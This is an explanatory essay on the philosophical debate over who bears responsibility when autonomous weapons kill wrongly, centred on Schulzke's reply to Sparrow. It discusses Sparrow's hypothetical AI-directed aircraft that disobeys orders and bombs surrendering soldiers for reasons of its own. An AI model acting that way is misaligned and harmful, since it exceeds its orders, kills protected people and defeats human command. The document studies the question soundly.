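# Marcus Schulzke on autonomous weapons and distributed moral responsibility

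## Why autonomous weapons raise a question of responsibility

Marcus Schulzke is a political scientist who writes on the ethics of war. He earned his doctorate at the University at Albany in 2013 with a dissertation on how soldiers make ethical decisions in counterinsurgency (war against rebels who live among civilians). He was a lecturer in international relations at the University of York when he published his book on drones, *The Morality of Drone Warfare and the Politics of Regulation* (2016). In an earlier article, *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), he argued that when a weapon picks its own targets, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can still be held responsible for what it does.

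Schulzke was arguing against Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. Sparrow had argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes, and that armies therefore ought not to use such weapons. His argument depends on several terms that people often use loosely.

### The terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and explains how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle.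 The person who switched it on does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do some of the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

Governments have been slower to agree on wording. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that in September 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits particular kinds of arms, agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It therefore covers a wide range of systems. Sparrow had a much narrower class of machine in mind, and the difference matters to the question of responsibility.

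Just war theory is the set of moral principles about when a state may start a war and how anyone may fight one. Sparrow's argument concerns the principles about fighting, called *jus in bello*. The best known of these, discrimination, requires combatants to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, such as civilians and soldiers who have surrendered.

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does a wrong for which someone ought to answer, but we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. The phrase comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article mostly about civilian machines. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. On this view, a manufacturer transfers control, and therefore responsibility, to the operator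 by providing a manual that specifies what the machine will do.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and a record of how hard each stretch was to cross. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would have to face the responsibility gap. Three years later, Sparrow drew the opposite practical conclusion about weapons. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), Oimann (2023) credits Matthias with the term and Sparrow with applying the idea to war.

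"Responsible" can mean that someone deserves blame for a past act, or that someone has a duty to prevent future ones. An officer might perfectly carry out a duty to ensure that a weapon works reliably and stays inside a set area, and the weapon might still kill someone it should not have. The dead person's family can still ask who is to blame, even though nobody failed in a duty. Sparrow's question is about moral and legal blame, which requires more than being one of the causes.

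Oimann separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack, the case is easy because that person has used a tool to commit a crime. A responsibility gap can open only in hard cases, where the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly.

Diplomatic drafts tend to avoid this question. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that negotiates on these weapons under the convention, contains a provisional agreement that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also says that states should keep the weapons within a responsible chain of command, in which orders pass down through the ranks and accountability passes up. This is a sensible instruction for the future, but it does not answer Sparrow's question of whether it would be fair to blame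 the officer. Sparrow also thinks that a machine cannot take the blame, at least for the foreseeable future.

### The machine Sparrow has in mind

Sparrow begins with the military hardware of the early 2000s, including a small turbine-powered munition that the US Air Force was developing to search 33 square miles, identify targets such as missile launchers, and choose among three warhead settings. He grants that many weapons called autonomous are only "fire and forget" systems, which raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons do not.

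Sparrow is worried about a later weapon, which would act on reasons that depend on its own internal states. He describes these states, in quotation marks, as "desires", "beliefs" and "values". The weapon could revise them and learn from experience, so its conduct would be partly unpredictable, though not random. Sparrow is agnostic about whether any machine will really be autonomous in this sense, but he wants to take the possibility seriously and examine its implications.

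Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that when agents act autonomously, their acts originate in them and reflect their own ends, so nobody else is responsible for those acts. In an endnote, he admits that this is an oversimplification, since others who helped or set up the circumstances may share some of the responsibility, but he thinks the basic point still holds. This is a large admission to leave in an endnote, because Schulzke wants to hold people responsible for contributing to outcomes in just these ways.

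An army might avoid the problem by having a person approve every shot. Sparrow raised this with the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a project that was to make much of the army's equipment capable of running unmanned, and the manager insisted that a human would always give approval. Sparrow accepts that such a rule would work in the short to medium term but doubts that it would last. Combat is speeding up, and especially in the air, there may eventually be too little time for a person to make a decision. The radio link between weapon and operator is also an obvious target for jamming or attack. Once one country fields weapons that need no approval, every other country has a strong reason to follow. Even a person who makes the final decision may be relying on a machine's judgement, as when a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has labelled hostile.

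### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine knew the situation and the likely consequences and had reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten other enemy troops, test its weapons, or avenge fellow robots. None of these reasons would justify the act, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

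These stipulations make the example a hard case. If it involved a malfunction, we could look for a careless engineer, and if it involved an ambiguous order, we could look for a careless officer.

They also set the example apart from the danger that worries humanitarian lawyers today. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that it is hard to picture realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on surrendering soldiers. A person's status can change in the moments before a strike, and a stored target profile is poorly suited to detecting the change. The near-term fear is therefore of a weapon that cannot recognise a surrender, whereas Sparrow's machine recognises one and attacks anyway. Blame may be easier to assign for the cruder weapon, since somebody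 chose to send it where people might surrender, and Sparrow himself is willing to hold officers responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable.

### Why somebody has to answer

Sparrow argues against using a weapon if no one can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He holds that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths of the enemies killed in it, and for civilian deaths in particular. This principle covers lawful killings as well as crimes. Sparrow supports it by citing the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). His central reason is that we fail to respect our enemies, and treat them "like vermin", if nobody takes responsibility for the decision to kill them. He adds that their relatives are owed an account of why they died, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

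He also argues that rules such as discrimination govern what people do, so they cannot be applied unless we can identify the people whose conduct they govern. He adds that if courts cannot identify those responsible for war crimes, they cannot prosecute anyone, which would have disastrous effects on how armies behave.

A weapon violates the principle when its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. Sparrow treats occasional accidents without a culprit as regrettable failures to meet this standard, not as grounds for condemning the weapon. He suggests that the difficulty of holding anyone responsible is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody who lays a mine decides who in particular will step on it. On this point he cites Nagel and Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, the best-known modern work of just war theory.

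### The designers, the commander and the machine

Sparrow then considers who could be blamed, starting with the designers and programmers. He would blame them if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the responsibility passes to whoever used it despite the warning. More importantly, a system that learns may make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

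The officer who ordered the weapon into action is a stronger candidate, and Sparrow notes that the armed forces prefer this answer. An artillery commander accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow says the same might hold for an autonomous weapon if its autonomy amounted only to unpredictability. But advocates of these weapons promise that they will choose targets, and perhaps choose them well. The officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it. The more the weapon determines the choice, the less fair it is to punish the officer for it, until at some point it is no longer fair.

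The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a fit object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. He considers punishing a robot by docking its wages, or by restraining, damaging or destroying it. None of these counts as punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person. We would have to grieve for its destruction as we do for a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war in place of soldiers. Sparrow doubts that such a machine will ever exist.

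Sparrow uses a comparison with child soldiers to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough to clear its commander of blame but not autonomous enough to take the blame itself. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not control what they do there. But children cannot grasp the full moral meaning of killing, and we do not think they are fit for punishment. The problem is not that children are unreliable, since, as Sparrow observes, a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

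He pictures a scale. At the bottom are things with little or no autonomy, whose effects are the responsibility of whoever put them in place, and at the top are full moral agents, who answer for themselves. In between lies a region with blurred edges where neither rule works. Sparrow thinks that machines will enter this region from below, and he finds it hard to see how they would ever leave it at the top. (The comparison is not entirely on his side. Many people would blame a massacre by child soldiers on the adults who armed them, although blame for arming a child is not quite the same as blame for each killing.)

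An army could simply decree that the officer is responsible. Sparrow objects that using the weapon with no one responsible wrongs the people it may kill, but that the decree would instead wrong the officer, who may face punishment for acts beyond any officer's control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical for the foreseeable future.

### Where a critic could object

Someone who wants to resist this conclusion has several premises to choose from.

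- **Somebody must be answerable for the deaths.** Matthias points out that when an accident is no one's fault, society often blames nobody and shares the cost, through taxes or insurance for example. A critic could say the same about some deaths in war. The price would be giving up Sparrow's thought about what we owe our enemies, or finding another way to honour it.
- **Blame requires control over the particular act.** The officer does not choose the target but does choose whether to send the weapon, where, and with what knowledge of its habits. If that is control enough, Sparrow has cleared the officer too quickly.
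- **It is unfair to punish people for what they did not control.** This looks less certain if the officer agreed beforehand to bear the blame.
- **Only a being that can suffer can be responsible.** Sparrow assumes that responsibility implies fitness for punishment and that punishment implies suffering. Other theories of punishment might loosen the second link, as he partly concedes in a note on rehabilitation.
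- **Armies will field machines from the middle of the scale.** The weapons that the ICRC describes as already in use sit near the bottom of it, where Sparrow himself sees no special problem. A machine with ends of its own might also be a machine that no competent force would want, or one that a force would keep on a short leash.
- **The machine's autonomy shuts out everyone else's responsibility.** Sparrow tests the designers, the officer and the machine one at a time, and rejects each because none could fairly carry the whole of the blame. He does not ask whether several people could each carry a part of it, even though his endnote allows that responsibility can be shared. Schulzke builds his answer on that possibility.

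## How Schulzke assigns responsibility along the chain of command

Schulzke thinks the military chain of command provides an answer to Sparrow's question. A military hierarchy divides responsibility among decision makers at different levels and constrains the autonomy of the agents within it. Schulzke argues that if an army uses autonomous weapons as agents in this hierarchy, we can hold their creators and their civilian and military superiors responsible for what the weapons do.

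Schulzke's conclusion applies only to autonomous weapons that operate under orders and superiors. It leaves open how to assign responsibility for a weapon that nobody supervises. Those he holds responsible include many civilians, such as engineers and defence ministers, but not the machine itself.

Schulzke rejects Sparrow's premise that when an agent is autonomous, no one else is responsible for what it does. He holds that an agent in a hierarchy is never autonomous enough to absolve everyone above it of responsibility.

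Schulzke's position is unusual because he gives the weapon something like a soldier's place in the hierarchy but still denies that there is a responsibility gap. Oimann observes that writers who deny the gap mostly treat the weapon as a tool, whose "decisions" are only delayed human decisions, while those who believe in the gap tend to compare the weapon to a soldier.

### How a hierarchy divides decisions

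Armies divide decisions among levels of command. The Strategy Bridge's *Warbot Ethics*, an article on military robots, describes the American practice as central planning with decentralised execution. Letting a lieutenant decide to use nuclear weapons would be unwise, but the president could not practically approve every rifle shot. Rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force) help determine how much each level may decide for itself.

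People at different levels are therefore responsible for different things. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share*, which defends human responsibility for autonomous weapons but does not cite Schulzke, gives the example of the American fire-bombing of Japan in the Second World War. General Curtis LeMay commanded the bombers. Robert McNamara, who helped plan the campaign and later became US Secretary of Defense, said that he and LeMay had been "behaving as war criminals". Schieman has never heard anyone propose prosecuting the bombardiers. They dropped the bombs, but LeMay had chosen the ends, and a bombardier was in no position to judge whether burning a city was proportionate to the military gain.

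Even a pilot in the cockpit may decide little. Oimann summarises research by Merel Ekelhof on an F-16 attacking a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other air force staff plan the mission in detail and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies within range of the target, enters the coordinates and presses a switch. If the bomb hits the planned target and the building turns out to be a school, the planners will have to answer most of the questions.

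Soldiers answer to their commander for how they carry out orders, and the commander answers for the decisions, even when a subordinate carries them out. Oimann places Schulzke among several authors who think this chain of accountability can solve the problem of responsibility, at least in part. Another is the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who compares a military robot to a child gardening with a parent. The child may do most of the digging, but the parent suggested the project and supervises it.

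### Why limited autonomy matters

Soldiers use their own judgement all the time. A sentry at a checkpoint has to decide in seconds whether an approaching car is a threat, but somebody else chose the site of the checkpoint, the warning signs and the conditions for opening fire. If the sentry killed a family, we would want to know about those choices as well as the sentry's, and we would not think the sentry's freedom to hold fire cleared everyone else. Schieman says that if Sparrow's account of autonomy were strictly true, no soldier would ever have acted autonomously in war, because soldiers' ends are never wholly their own.

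A defender of Sparrow could reply that this does not address his argument, which concerns a machine that can reject its programmed rules. An engineer who removes that ability has built a different machine, and so succeeds only by "avoiding the philosophical challenge", as Champagne and Tonkens (2013) put it in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They make this objection to several proposals to build limits into military robots, but do not discuss Schulzke's.

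The complaint is stronger against limits in the software than against a chain of command, which restricts what agents are *permitted* to do but leaves them able to disobey. The US Navy already separates permission from ability. Its Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can engage targets by itself, but Schieman explains that policy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence at close range. Against more distant threats, the system recommends targets and a person decides. Whoever widened that permission would be responsible for doing so, whatever the machine then did.

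Disobedience is the harder problem, because the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers has presumably broken its orders. Schieman describes a case from a human army. Steven Green, an American private in Iraq, left his post with other soldiers, and together they raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. Nobody had ordered any of it. But the army had waived Green's criminal record to enlist him, and his superiors kept him armed and on duty although he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had listed his interests on a mental health form as "None other than killing Iraqis".

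Schieman concludes that Green's blame and his superiors' blame are largely independent. The superiors would have been negligent even if Green had never killed anyone, and their negligence does not reduce his guilt. This supports Schulzke's argument by showing that superiors can still be blamed when an agent breaks every rule. The support is limited, however, because Green himself was convicted of murder and sentenced to life in prison. If a machine had done the killing, only the negligent officers would be left to blame, and negligence is a lesser wrong than murder.

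### Command responsibility in law

This reasoning resembles the legal doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Its best-known precedent is the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whom the United States executed after the Second World War because he had not stopped his troops from committing atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman takes the case to show that commanders are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

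Treaties differ on what a superior must have known to be liable. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), superiors are liable if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is broader. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes, it covers a military commander who "should have known" in the circumstances, so it may apply to one who never received such information. National law can lag behind both treaties. Schieman points out that the US military's criminal code has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders on this basis.

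The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly. Most courts have used it to hold superiors liable for subordinates' crimes, so it requires a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. Oimann reports that some scholars think the doctrine cannot extend to machines for this reason. A commander may also authorise a weapon long before it attacks, and can then deny knowing what it would do. The duty to punish offenders serves no purpose when the offender is an aircraft. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the doctrine makes the lack of accountability worse.

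Oimann lists Schulzke's article among discussions of command responsibility, but Schulzke's moral claim differs from the legal doctrine of that name. The doctrine applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their authority. Schulzke also includes the weapon's creators, who may have no authority over anyone in the field. A moral claim about divided responsibility can also cover what people actively did, such as approving a bad design, and it requires neither a guilty subordinate nor proof that would satisfy a court. Schulzke could therefore be right about who deserves blame even if a prosecutor could charge nobody.

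Existing law might still hold some of these people responsible in other ways. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) find that a court could convict individuals who develop or use such a weapon intending to attack protected people. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and it is unclear when a developer's work amounts to taking part in one. States have agreed that these weapons belong within a responsible chain of command, but Bo and colleagues say it is still unclear what that chain would look like.

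### The surrendering soldiers, traced up the chain

Sparrow's example, with invented faults added, can illustrate how divided responsibility might work. Suppose the aircraft bombed the surrendering column because it calculated that guarding prisoners would slow the advance.

The first people to consider are the officials who approved the weapon. Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons for compliance with the law, and these officials passed the aircraft after trials in which no enemy surrendered. That would be a serious and plausible failure. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes computer simulations without civilians that defence consultants use to study tactics, and which indirectly influence what the military buys. The officials might also have approved a system that could not explain its choice of targets, which,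 according to *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, makes a proper legal review difficult.

Sparrow would also blame the developers. They had noticed in testing that the aircraft counted prisoners as a cost to the mission, but they left this out of the documents they gave the army because fixing it would have delayed delivery.

A senior officer then wrote rules of engagement that allowed the aircraft to attack any enemy column in a large area without human approval, although intelligence reports indicated that enemy units there were close to surrendering. The officer could have confined the aircraft to certain hours, places or types of target, or required a person to approve attacks on troops. Schieman describes such limits as an ordinary part of mission planning, with or without autonomous weapons.

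The officer who deployed the aircraft had skipped the training on its limitations. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility in teams of people and machines, holds that a responsible commander must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use. Suppose also that a patrol radioed that the column was waving white flags, and the officer had time to call the aircraft back but did not. The officer is the easiest of the four to blame, because the officer knew that these particular soldiers were waving white flags, whereas the developers knew only about a tendency in the machine.

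Each of these people did something wrong that made the deaths more likely, though none of them chose to kill prisoners. On Schulzke's view, this does not leave a responsibility gap, because responsibility does not depend on one person having controlled everything.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* describes a case with subtler faults, in which programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The commanders accept this role but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. According to the paper, this arguably leaves a responsibility gap, since no individual both understands the machine's limits and realises that its behaviour will count as their own. Someone who divides responsibility would still find smaller failings. The programmers should have made sure that the commanders understood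 the limits, and whoever sent the commanders to war without enough training should answer for that.

In a version of the case where no one is at fault, the officials tested the aircraft against hundreds of staged surrenders, and it behaved perfectly. The developers disclosed everything they knew. The rules were tight, the deploying officer was well trained, and no report of white flags came in. In combat, the aircraft reached a conclusion it had never reached in testing and bombed the column. Smith thinks a weapon could make an unlawful attack like this even when everyone does what they reasonably can to foresee failures.

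Knowing that a machine which learns might behave unexpectedly is not enough to put someone at fault when it does. Every commander knows that some soldier might murder a prisoner, yet we do not blame commanders who trained and supervised their soldiers properly. If the mere possibility of a crime were enough for blame, it would be wrong to use the weapon at all, and the ban Sparrow wants would follow, though for a different reason from his.

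Another reply is that superiors are responsible for the weapon because of the post they hold. Champagne and Tonkens cite a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what the officers under their command do, even when the captain had no connection to it. This would give the dead soldiers' families someone to hold responsible, but it would also punish someone who had done nothing wrong, which Sparrow thought unfair.

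Smith would have institutions assign the consequences by the rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the young lieutenant or the company executive. For instance, the manufacturer might pay compensation while the commander's career suffered. This spreads the burden more fairly, but Smith acknowledges that it assigns accountability by fairness and effectiveness "rather than direct moral responsibility", which is what Sparrow had asked about.

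Schulzke may not need to find a culprit for every wrongful attack, since Sparrow objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. If most wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons could be traced to failings like those of the four people above, attacks in which nobody was at fault would be rare tragedies of the kind Sparrow already accepts. How rare they would be depends on how well people can foresee what a learning machine will do.

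## Whether commanders can fairly be blamed for a machine's choices

Schulzke wrote that commanders would be responsible for autonomous weapons "to roughly the same extent as they are now", because they can limit what a weapon does much as they limit what soldiers do. Later writers, often without mentioning Schulzke, have disputed whether commanders have enough control and knowledge to bear that responsibility.

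### Control over a risk

Sparrow cleared the officer of blame because the officer does not control which targets the weapon picks. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have enough of it. He cites Schulzke only in a footnote, as someone who thinks responsibility might be shared.

On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls whether something happens if there is an order the commander could give such that:

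- if the commander gave the order, it would happen in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if the commander did not give the order, it would not happen in any of them.

In other words, the outcome changes when the order does. This is a demanding test, since an order that only makes an outcome more likely fails it.

Commanders sometimes control what an autonomous weapon does. If a commander orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does, the commander controlled that outcome, because without the order the compound would still be standing.

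Now suppose the commander orders the drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no radio contact during the mission. The drone finds a truck, classifies it as a legitimate target and destroys it. The commander did not control whether the drone would destroy that truck, because in similar situations the same order would have led it to a different truck, or to nothing at all. But the commander did control whether an armed drone would be over the region and might bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome". He thinks control over it is all the control the commander needs to be responsible for taking the risk.

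Sparrow could accept much of this, because he never denied that officers decide whether to send the weapon. His objection is that this decision does not make it fair to blame them for what the weapon then chooses. Himmelreich tries to show that such blame can be fair with the example of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. The example is persuasive partly because the killer wants a death and knows one will occur, whereas a commander who sends a drone after legitimate targets wants no unlawful deaths and may well cause none.

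His other example is closer to the commander's position. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, who will die without help. Everyone knows the attempt is risky, and the climber and one ranger die. We can ask the commander to explain the decision, and perhaps to apologise, even if it was the right one. Himmelreich calls this being answerable. Blame would require something more, such as negligence or recklessness. Answerability gives the relatives of dead soldiers a person who must give them reasons, which is part of what Sparrow said they were owed, but it does not give a court anyone to convict.

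Himmelreich also describes a way to argue for the stronger conclusion that the commander is responsible for the strike itself. On "tracing" theories, people can be responsible for something they could not control if it resulted from an earlier act they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but could have decided not to drive. This suits Schulzke's view, since many of the people he holds responsible act long before the attack. But we blame the driver because driving drunk is wrong. If sending the drone was a reasonable decision, tracing the deaths back to it does not identify anyone who did wrong.

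### What a commander can know

Himmelreich thinks commanders will usually know enough to be responsible. Everyone knows that soldiers and weapons sometimes hit the wrong people, and armies test new weapons and tell commanders how reliable they are. He does not claim this is conclusive. This knowledge shows that a commander could foresee *some* mistake, which is a low standard.

Oimann, who counts both Schulzke and Himmelreich among the writers who rely on military hierarchy, does not object to delegation itself, and grants that responsibility still passes up the chain when human subordinates use their own discretion. But Oimann argues that a commander can fairly be held responsible only if they knew, or ought to have known, that an action would lead to a particular bad result. Nobody can fully predict how a learning weapon's software will interact with its surroundings and the enemy. At worst,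 the commander would be blamed merely for holding a certain rank.

Oimann also raises a difference in training that bears on Schulzke's comparison with soldiers. Commanders train their soldiers, and can notice which are reckless and keep them off patrol. But people the commander may never have met will have shaped most of an autonomous weapon's behaviour, so it is doubtful that the commander has as much power over the weapon as over a platoon.

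Schulzke can reply that he also holds the developers responsible, because they shaped what the commander could not. Answers of this kind do not satisfy Oimann. A manufacturer's responsibility for a safe design does not settle who is responsible for how the weapon is used. Developers now make some targeting decisions that users once made, but Oimann wants an account of how this makes developers responsible for a particular bad outcome. Schulzke's reply also fails if the developers, like the commander, could not have predicted the weapon's behaviour.

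Speed makes the problem worse, because a system acting at machine speed may do harm before it produces any information that could warn a commander. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* makes this point about cyber weapons that act without human approval.

The paper also discusses the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal judges refused to base command responsibility on negligence. They held that superiors are liable only if information available to them put them on notice of offences, and that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. By that standard, knowing that mistakes are bound to happen, as Himmelreich observes, would not be enough to convict a commander. The International Criminal Court might decide differently under its broader standard.

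Schulzke is making a moral claim, so the Blaškić ruling does not refute it. Somebody decided to let the system act faster than any person could follow, and we can ask what they knew at the time. The lack of a warning during a cyber attack would be no excuse if testing had shown that the weapon sometimes spread to hospitals, but it would be a good excuse if careful testing had shown no such thing.

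### Blame among many people

Dividing responsibility also runs into the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a harm to which many people contributed. Part of the difficulty is practical. Schulzke held that commanders and developers share blame according to how far each contributed to the wrong by acting or failing to act. To apply this, investigators would have to find out what dozens or hundreds of people did. That could be very hard if the software has changed since it left the factory, or if a government keeps the records secret.

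Oimann points out that perfect information might not be enough. Sometimes it seems right to hold an organisation responsible for a harm even though it would be unfair to hold any of its members responsible. Oimann thinks this differs from a responsibility gap, because we can still hold the organisation responsible.

Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, suggests looking to the organisations that design and develop the weapons. This would probably not satisfy Sparrow, who ties responsibility to punishment and punishment to suffering. Champagne and Tonkens argue that fining a corporation punishes only because it hurts people who would have shared in the profits. Wood (2024), replying to a later article by Taylor, says that in almost all cases one or more people will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. The disagreement with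 Sparrow is over whether their responsibility extends to everything that follows.

Some writers try to remove the problem by asking what kind of thing the weapon is. Robillard's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) separates worries about proliferation or abuse by states from the claim that these weapons are wrong in principle because they create a responsibility gap. According to Oimann, Robillard thinks an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or an institution constructed by people. If it is an institution, its "choices" are the work of the people who set it up. This is close to Schulzke's view, and Himmelreich's footnote lists the two together.

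Oimann argues that sharing responsibility does not make each person's part smaller, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility for an outcome that people must divide. If two people together push a man off a bridge, each is a murderer, and a third helper would not make the other two any less guilty. A general therefore cannot claim to be less to blame just because the manufacturer was careless too.

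The same reasoning limits what Schulzke can achieve by distributing responsibility. If there is no fixed amount of it to share out, there may be none when something terrible happens. Each person's blame depends on what that person did and knew, so if everyone involved acted reasonably, nobody is to blame, however many people took part.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, do not cite Schulzke, but they agree with him that people higher up are responsible when a nearly autonomous machine kills unjustly. They use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him, citing the case of James Bulger, a toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered in Britain in 1993. They say that if the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it.

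They reach a different verdict on the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa that abducted children and made them fight. For those killings they blame its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him, because they armed the children and led them into attacks where unjust killings were likely. In the same way, it is negligent to give a learner the car keys and let them drive alone. (This comparison works well against an army that sends out a machine it knows to be incompetent. It is less help when the machine has, so to speak, passed its driving test.)

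Simpson and Müller think that even when a machine is as reliable as it ought to be, it can cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. They call the required level of reliability a tolerance level, and it depends on the cost of making the system safer, the system's value, and who bears the risk if it fails. Their example is a bridge. If it collapses because someone drives a 7-ton truck over it when it is marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

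With weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would keep the weapon within its specified uses. Suppose the level allowed a weapon to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, a ratio Simpson and Müller use only as an illustration. If everyone did their job, the weapon would still kill innocent people, and nobody would be to blame for their deaths.

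They accept this only if a non-combatant faces a lower risk of being unjustly killed by a force that includes autonomous weapons than by an all-human force. That lower risk must also be as low as technology allows.

Simpson and Müller argue that a lower death toll overall would not be enough, using an example taken partly from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we expect 40 to die. One policy would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. We would then expect only 11 deaths, but that million would each face five times their original risk. Simpson and Müller find this objectionable. They would welcome a policy that removed the risk for half the population and cut it to 1 in a million for the other half, because everyone would be safer and about 10 people would die. They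 think autonomous weapons could work like this, by taking one side's soldiers out of danger while making the other side's civilians somewhat safer.

Simpson and Müller note that experts disagree on the empirical question of whether any weapon would meet these conditions. Even a weapon that endangered civilians less in each operation could kill more of them in total if it led governments to fight more often. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the worry that such weapons make it too easy to go to war, but do not try to answer it.

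Their account helps Schulzke by specifying what engineers, regulators and commanders must each do to avoid being at fault. But it also creates a difficulty for him, because Sparrow objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. The better an army regulates its weapons, the fewer wrongful deaths there should be, but the larger the share that will be nobody's fault. If everyone met the standard, nobody would be at fault for any of them. Schulzke would then have to say that what matters is the number of such deaths, whereas Sparrow could insist that each victim was owed someone who would answer for the killing.

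### Agreeing to take the blame

Champagne and Tonkens, who do not cite Schulzke either, want someone to answer for every death. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person agrees beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A president or general would accept this as a condition of office, in exchange for the prestige of the post, and would receive praise for the weapon's successes as well as blame for its crimes. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed consent makes it fair. They hold that nobody should deploy the weapon unless someone has accepted this responsibility.

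The proposal would probably make leaders more careful, but it is less clear that it would make them blameworthy. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend cannot pay, so consent can make it fair to impose a burden. But an innocent person who volunteers to serve a murderer's prison sentence does not become guilty of the murder, and we would not think justice had been done. Champagne and Tonkens reply that we need not assume that moral responsibility requires having caused the act. That may be right for debts, but it is much harder to accept for war crimes.

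A general who signs for and then deploys an obviously unsafe weapon deserves blame for that reckless decision, but would deserve it without having signed anything. The signature matters only when the decision was reasonable, which is also when punishment seems most unfair.

The consent also has to be free. Champagne and Tonkens say that an officer who is forced to accept the terms is not liable, and that whoever forced the officer arguably is. They suggest letting front-line soldiers formally record whether they are willing to use the machines. It is hard to know how freely a junior officer could refuse in the middle of a war.

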